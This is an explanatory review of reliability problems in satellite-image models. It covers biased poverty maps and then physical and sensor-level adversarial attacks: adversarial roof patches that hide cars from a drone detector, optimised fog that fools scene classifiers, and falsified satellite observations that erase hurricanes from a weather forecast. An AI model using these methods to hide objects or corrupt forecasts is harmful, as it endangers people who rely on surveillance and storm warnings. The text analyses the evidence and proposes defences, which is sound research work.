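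In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Tempov on surveys from 34 African countries and mapped the whole continent. When they tested it on surveyed countries left out of training, the squared correlation between estimated and true wealth stayed above 0.65, but the estimated level of wealth was less reliable. On that evidence, the map is better for ranking places within a country than for comparing places across a border. The test can't show how well the model works in countries without surveys, which may differ from those with them.

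Vision-language models have a similar gap. *CityLens* (2025) tested how well they predict social and economic indicators for cities. Their predictions explained 40% of the variation in six cities of the Global North and 17% in seven of the Global South, a group that here includes Moscow. Some tasks left out the Global South because good reference data did not exist.

### Neighbouring places in the test data

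A random split puts many test places next to training places, and neighbours tend to have similar wealth. Their images may also overlap. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) gave their model an image of each place measuring 6.72 kilometres on each side. If one village were 3 kilometres due east of another, their images would overlap by 55%. A model could do well on the second village by memorising the first, which would not help in a region without surveys.

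Algama and colleagues measured the effect. With a random split, their model found 87.0% of the poorest quarter of areas, compared with 82.9% when they kept all the areas of a larger division on the same side of the split. They then trained the model on eight of Sri Lanka's nine provinces and tested it on the ninth. It found 94.4% of the poorest quarter when the ninth was Western Province, but only 46.1% when it was Northern Province, where choosing at random would find 25%. The team did not test whether the low score came from the war in Northern Province, poorer phone coverage or something else.

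Even the stricter scores may be too high, because the team could not tell whether the network that processed the images had already been trained on labels from the test areas.

Aiken and colleagues chose random splits because, they argued, agencies would mostly use these maps to fill gaps between surveyed places. That choice is reasonable for a country with a recent national survey, but the paper's figures are probably too optimistic for a region that surveyors could not enter.

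### Remedies

Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. The first added one constant to all rural predictions and a separate constant to all urban predictions, so that each group's average matched the training data. This often brought the rural share of aid closer to the correct share, but it could make the error worse in the Philippines and the United States, and it created a new bias towards rural areas in Mexico. The second used separate cutoffs for urban and rural areas, and the resulting shares were statistically indistinguishable from the correct ones.

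Both corrections required reliable urban and rural labels for every place on the map. Neither helped much when the team predicted those labels from the images. Even when the rural share is correct, it can go to the wrong villages, as in the invented country.

*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) tested a correction for predictions that stay too close to the average. The correction removed almost all of this bias from the averages of regions with at least 100 surveyed clusters. But correcting a region's average does not show which of its villages are poorest.

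Giving models more information about location has done little. Algama and colleagues gave a model the difference between each area's satellite measurements and those of its neighbours, and the share of the poorest quarter that it found rose by only 0.17 percentage points. Ru and colleagues found that spatial methods improved overall accuracy but barely helped in the areas where models already did badly.

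Other kinds of data may help more. In Sri Lanka, the model found 86% of the 25 poorest larger divisions with all its data and 69% with satellite indicators alone. The full data included both phone records and features from a second set of images, so the phone records may not explain the whole improvement. In Bangladesh, according to Devpolicy Blog, a method using phone records identified 32% of the poorest households, while a model using household survey answers identified 52%.

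Pettersson and colleagues' model explained 75% of the variation in wealth across 38 African countries, but its estimates for single neighbourhoods were imprecise. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical 90% interval was 28.7 points wide, enough to include both households with few durable goods and households with televisions and refrigerators. When the poverty line was set at a score of 20, the model's best estimates put 20% of poor neighbourhoods above it. The researchers used surveys to settle the doubtful cases.

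The team then let the model leave a neighbourhood undecided. They used surveyed places to set its margins so that it would misclassify at most 5% of poor neighbourhoods and at most 5% of the others. It could classify 69% of neighbourhoods within those limits. In a simulated aid programme, officials paid the neighbourhoods the model classified as poor, excluded those it classified as not poor, and surveyed the rest. Across 17 countries, this delivered more aid per eligible recipient, on average, than paying everyone or surveying everyone. The comparison disadvantaged full surveys, however, because surveying every neighbourhood would have used the whole budget and left no money for aid.

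The 5% limit applies to poor neighbourhoods as a whole. If a tenth of them were urban, a programme could miss half of the urban ones and stay within the limit. Pettersson and colleagues suggest setting the margins separately for each group, which would require survey data from every group.

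## Attacks that act on the scene or the sensor

The errors in the flood maps and poverty maps arose without an attacker. Someone could also cause errors on purpose, perhaps to hide vehicles from an aerial survey or to remove a storm from a forecast. The attacks on the Segment Anything Model edited a digital image, but an outsider can rarely reach the file that a satellite system passes to its model. The outsider has to change what the sensor records by altering the ground, the air or the measurement itself.

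Unlike an edit to a digital image, which has to work on only one file, a pattern painted on a roof has to work on every image someone may take of it, in morning or afternoon light, from overhead or from one side, in clear air or haze.

### One change for many views

Researchers first debated this problem for self-driving cars. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) describes how one team dismissed adversarial examples as a practical concern for cars because many that worked from one viewpoint failed from others. A second team then designed changes for a range of viewpoints, and these often kept working when the viewpoint changed.

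The second team's method is called expectation over transformations. The attacker looks for the change r that

minimises F(r) = average over t of L(f(t(x, r)), ℓ) + λD(r).

Here x is the scene, and t is one set of viewing conditions, such as a particular angle, height and light. The sensor records the image t(x, r), and f is the model. The loss L is small when the model gives ℓ, the answer the attacker wants. D measures how conspicuous the change is, and λ sets the weight given to D. The search for prompts that lead to harmful pictures used a similar average, taken over the random noise from which a picture starts.

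Suppose a model is used on ten equally common views. One pattern fools it 95% of the time in the first view but only 10% of the time in each of the other nine, for an average of 18.5%. Another pattern fools it 60% of the time in every view. A tester who tried only the first view would choose the first pattern, even though the second works more often overall.

A high average success rate may not be enough for the attacker. A pattern that hides a car in 80% of images has only an 11% chance of hiding it in all of ten independent images. An analyst who needs to see the car only once would probably find it.

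### Repeated satellite views of one place

Czaja's team knew of no earlier study of adversarial examples in satellite images taken in visible light. The team described several difficulties for an attacker on the ground. One satellite image can be more than 11 kilometres across, so the attacker can change only a few small areas of it. Days pass between images, and crops may grow or snow may fall in the meantime. If the sensor records many spectral bands, the attacker can't choose the brightness of each band freely, because that depends on the material. But satellites pass on a regular schedule, so the attacker can predict much about the view.

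The team's version of the formula replaces the imagined views with real images of one place taken on different dates, so the pattern has to work despite changes in the scene as well as in the viewing conditions.

The experiment used 66 places with at least eight images each and a classifier that names what a site is used for. The researchers pasted a square pattern into the centre of each image, scaled to cover the same area of ground. They wanted the classifier to give a particular wrong answer: crop field, hospital, office building or park. They designed some patterns using the first image of a place and others using the first four. The table shows how often the classifier gave the intended wrong answer.

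| Side of the square | Designed on one image | Designed on four images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| 40 metres | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| 50 metres | 19.2% | 53.1% |

Designing on four images seems to help a lot, but these rates apparently count the design images themselves. If every place had eight images, a pattern that worked only on its design images would score 12.5% in the first column and 50% in the second. The measured rates are close to those figures. Scoring the patterns only on later images would have shown how well they carried over.

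The classifier also made many errors the team had not aimed for. With the smallest square designed on one image, it was wrong 38.1% of the time, more than three times the rate of the intended error. Covering the middle of a scene may by itself cause many of these errors, but the team did not report results for a blank or random square.

The experiment took place entirely in software, on images with little cloud, a high sun and a camera pointing nearly straight down. The largest square would cover a quarter of a hectare, so anyone trying it on real ground would need a lot of material and would be easy to notice.

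### Printed patterns and a car detector

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) carried out physical attacks outdoors in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. *CBA* (2023), which covers another such attack, still called physical attacks on aerial detection "somewhat scarce".

Du's team trained a common detector, YOLOv3, to find cars from above. The detector gives each possible car a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an object is to be there. With white-box access, the team designed patterns to lower that score, some placed on the car's roof and others on the ground around it. The team filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

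In software, the roof patterns lowered the average score by 71% in the street and 88% in the car park. The ground patterns, which the team tried only in the street, lowered it by 81%. Random patterns on the roof lowered it by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, and random patterns on the ground lowered it by 22%.

The next table shows how much the average score fell when the team printed the patterns and put them in place.

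| Place and conditions | Pattern | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, sun, standing | Roof | 75% | 72% | – |
| Street, shade, standing | Roof | 75% | 80% | – |
| Street, sun and shade, moving | Roof | 66% | 71% | – |
| Street, sun, standing | Ground | 57% | 25% | – |
| Car park, sun, standing | Roof | 49% | 25% | – |
| Car park, shade, standing | Roof | – | – | 79% |

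The paper's text gives a range of 25% to 85% for the fall in score, but the largest fall in its table is 80%. Light and movement made little difference in the street. Location seems to have mattered more, since a roof pattern on the white car in sunlight lowered the score by 72% in the street and 25% in the car park. The team used a different pattern, camera and height in each place, so the cause of this difference is unclear.

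The ground patterns did better than the roof patterns in software but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that a roof pattern stays in view and moves with the car, while a ground pattern depends on its exact position relative to the car.

A detector can still report a car whose score has fallen. If it reports anything that scores at least 0.5, it misses a car that normally scores 0.9 only when the score falls by more than 44%. With those numbers, it would miss the car in an average frame for nine of the 11 combinations in the table, but not for the two where the score falls by 25%.

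The outdoor results also include no random patterns for comparison. In the two cases with a 25% fall, the careful design may have added nothing, because random patterns often caused falls at least that large in software. The larger falls are more convincing, although the thousands of video frames used to measure them show only three cars.

Both cameras were far lower than a satellite. In a satellite image with 50-centimetre pixels, the width of a car roof just over a metre wide would span only two or three pixels, and most of a detailed pattern would blur away. The results are therefore better evidence about drones than about satellites.

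Woo and Lee repeated the software tests with similar results. Their paper also has a table of outdoor results, but they credit it to Du's team and the figures are the same, so it is not a second field trial.

In Woo and Lee's tests, preparing a pattern for simulated rain, fog and snow made it less effective by one measure and more effective by another, although both teams concluded that it does not help. In all six comparisons, patterns prepared for weather lowered the detector's scores less than unprepared ones did, but lowered its average precision, which reflects missed cars and false alarms, more. For roof patterns in clear conditions, average precision fell from 56.2% to 6.0% without weather preparation and to 4.1% with it. A random pattern produced most of that drop, lowering average precision to 20.0%.

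### Fog fitted to each image

An attacker might also try to disguise a change as weather. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) present FogFool, which adds artificial fog to an overhead image and adjusts the fog until a classifier gives the wrong answer. They tested it on eight classifiers and two image collections of scenes such as airports, forests and golf courses.

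Among images that the classifier had got right, FogFool with white-box access changed the answer for 96.8% in one collection and 99.96% in the other. The team then designed fog on three of the classifiers and tried it on the other five, where it succeeded on 51.6% and 83.7% of images.

The best competing attack reached 50.6% and 76.3% on those five classifiers. On the first collection, FogFool's small lead came mainly from AlexNet, the oldest of the five. Competing attacks did better on the three newest.

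When the team added fog of the same density without adjusting it, most classifiers kept over 90% of their normal accuracy, so the adjustment caused nearly all the damage. Under the published settings, and ignoring some smoothing, this slight adjustment changed pixel values by at most about 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Zhuang and colleagues tested their fog only in software, and the results give little reason to think that anyone could produce it outdoors, although it does look like fog and they call it "physically plausible". In one of the image collections, a pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. An attacker would have to control the brightness of real fog to within a few per cent over areas not much larger than that, and hold it still until the satellite passed. Heavy JPEG compression, which many digital images go through anyway, cut the attack's success rate on one classifier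 from 96.6% to 30.1%.

FogFool is a more plausible threat from an attacker who can already edit the image file. Someone checking the image might mistake the change for bad weather.

### False observations in a weather forecast

Some attackers may have direct access to a sensor. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) considers an attacker who controls a weather satellite, perhaps through sabotage or because their government operates it. The target was GenCast, a Google model that forecasts global weather. GenCast is a diffusion model, like many image generators, but its input and output are numbers such as temperature, wind speed and air pressure.

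Weather services combine readings from satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft with their previous short forecast to produce a grid of estimates for the whole Earth. The grid here has 65,160 points and more than five million values. GenCast uses the two latest grids to predict the next one, then repeats the process to forecast further ahead.

The attack adds a little noise to the values in both grids. The researchers based their estimate of how much one satellite could add on the number of weather satellites in use, about 100. They limited the increase in noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the typical gap between the short forecast and the finished grid.

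According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. In the experiments, though, the percentages refer to the amount of noise, not the share of measurements changed.

To invent extreme weather, the team chose 100 populated places and dates in 2022 and altered the grids from two days before. An increase in noise of about 0.08% was enough, on average, to make GenCast predict extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. "Extreme" meant roughly the top 1% for that variable. The full 0.25% had these average effects on the forecast:

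- wind speed rose by 30.7 metres per second, or 111 kilometres per hour
- temperature rose by 24.6°C
- rainfall over 12 hours rose by 221 millimetres

The team also altered past weather data so that forecasts missed real disasters. The changes moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans and removed from the forecast the rain that Cyclone Amphan brought to South Asia in 2020. Tiny changes can have such effects because they add up, as in the attacks on image models.

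Imgrund and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access to the forecasting model, which is realistic because developers have published the leading models. Controlling one satellite may not be enough, however. The team altered the finished grids, but a satellite operator can alter only the readings that go into them, and would have to work out how the weather service will combine those readings with everyone else's. The attack also uses the exact values in the grids, which nobody knows until the readings have arrived, so a real attacker would have to work from a prediction.

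The altered data would be hard to spot, since the team's detection rate stayed below 3.1% even under ideal conditions for the defender. But the forecast itself may look suspicious. When the team hid the European heat wave of 2006, GenCast predicted 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably question in midsummer.

The team recommends delaying large-scale use of such models until weather services can fully trust their data. That is a strong conclusion, because the attack skipped the step that combines the readings. A good next test would be to falsify one satellite's readings, run them through that step and measure how much of the effect on the forecast remains.

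### Average damage and worst-case damage

All these attackers look for the change that does the most harm. Ordinary blur, haze and sensor faults don't aim at anything, so testers usually measure their average effect. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, did this for geospatial foundation models on six tasks, including naming scenes, outlining land cover and answering questions about an image. They applied 12 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity and calculated

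drop = accuracy on clean images − average accuracy over the corruptions.

The average can hide a serious weakness. The table shows accuracy at naming scenes for five of the models.

| Model | Clean images | Average of 12 corruptions | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP (large) | 97.4% | 91.8% | 71.0% (motion blur) |
| VHM | 80.6% | 76.7% | 59.7% (motion blur) |
| SATLAS | 90.9% | 74.1% | 32.4% (motion blur) |
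| SatMAE | 72.1% | 59.9% | 28.3% (haze) |
| RVSA | 84.6% | 55.3% | 23.5% (motion blur) |

VHM had the smallest drop, 3.9 points, but GeoRSCLIP was more accurate under all 12 corruptions. A small drop is therefore not a good reason to choose a model that started out less accurate.

Even the last column does not show what an attacker could do, because nobody fitted the blur or haze to a particular image and model. FogFool gives a more direct comparison. Ordinary fog did most classifiers little harm, but adjusted fog of the same density nearly always fooled them, so a good average result is very weak evidence of resistance to attack.

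The average is still the better measure of everyday reliability, provided the corruptions resemble those that occur in use. *REOBench* gives all 12 corruptions equal weight, although an operator may see haze every week and a gap in the sensor data once a year.

### What developers of geospatial models test

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers on geospatial foundation models and found only one model, HyperSIGMA, whose developers reported testing it against adversarial attacks. They found no paper that measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right.

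Calibration matters because users often rely on confidence to decide what to check, as with the uncertain pixels of a flood map.

Lehmann and colleagues measured the calibration of 16 image encoders, some trained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs. On two collections of clean colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 for both groups. Under the third level of simulated cloud, the gap grew to 0.44 for the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.25 for those trained on photographs.

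In one test, the models' average accuracy was 15% at the highest level of cloud. Thick cloud can hide a scene completely, making it impossible for any model to identify. A useful model would report low confidence in such cases, but the tested models mostly stayed confident. They almost always answered, even when allowed to decline if unsure.

Standard remedies did not solve the problem. One method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

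By the third level of severity, the encoders' ranking on clean images was also a poor predictor of their ranking on corrupted ones. A developer who chooses a model by its score on clean images may therefore choose badly for cloudy regions, even if no one attacks it.

### Whether such attacks deserve the effort

The evidence for attacks on the scene or the sensor comes from experiments, most of which skipped the hardest practical step, testing the attack outdoors. Only Du's team did this, and never from the height of a satellite.

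An attacker who wants to hide a car may also have easier options, such as parking it in a garage or covering it with a tarpaulin, neither of which requires access to the detector. In Woo and Lee's software test, even a random pattern on the roof caused most of the drop in the detector's performance.

Ordinary faults are also likely to cause far more errors than attacks. Suppose an operator processes a million images a year, a tenth of them are hazy or blurred, and accuracy on those falls by 5.6 percentage points, as GeoRSCLIP's did on average. The haze and blur would cause 5,600 extra errors, while attackers who targeted ten images and succeeded every time would add ten.

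These attacks are worth testing for because the attacker chooses the place and time, and so which ten images are affected. Those images might show a military vehicle, or a hurricane two days before landfall. If the model is published, the attacker can also prepare at home and needs to reach the scene only once.

Attacks on the image file are a further concern when someone can tamper with the data after the satellite has sent them. In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) tested how well 20 kinds of vision model could recognise manipulated satellite images. The models recognised AI-generated changes and pasted patterns better than subtle changes to the pixels, which they often confused with authentic images. They were also less reliable on kinds of manipulation that were not in their training data.

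Testing for these attacks seems justified when someone has a reason to cause a particular error and a realistic way to reach the scene or the data. Vehicle detection for security and automated storm warnings both meet these conditions. For soil or land-cover maps, developers would probably prevent more errors by spending the money on problems with cloud, blur and calibration.

Where testing is worthwhile, software trials can come first because they need few resources. A field trial should then test random patterns of the same size as the attack pattern, use more than a few vehicles and take images from the same height as the real system.

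Some defences are easier to justify because they also catch ordinary faults. An operator can compare images from several dates, or check an optical image against radar, because a pattern designed for visible light may not affect a radar echo. A weather service can rebuild the grid without one satellite's readings and rerun the forecast. If a predicted hurricane then disappears, the satellite may be faulty or someone may have tampered with it, and in either case a forecaster should check its readings before issuing a warning.
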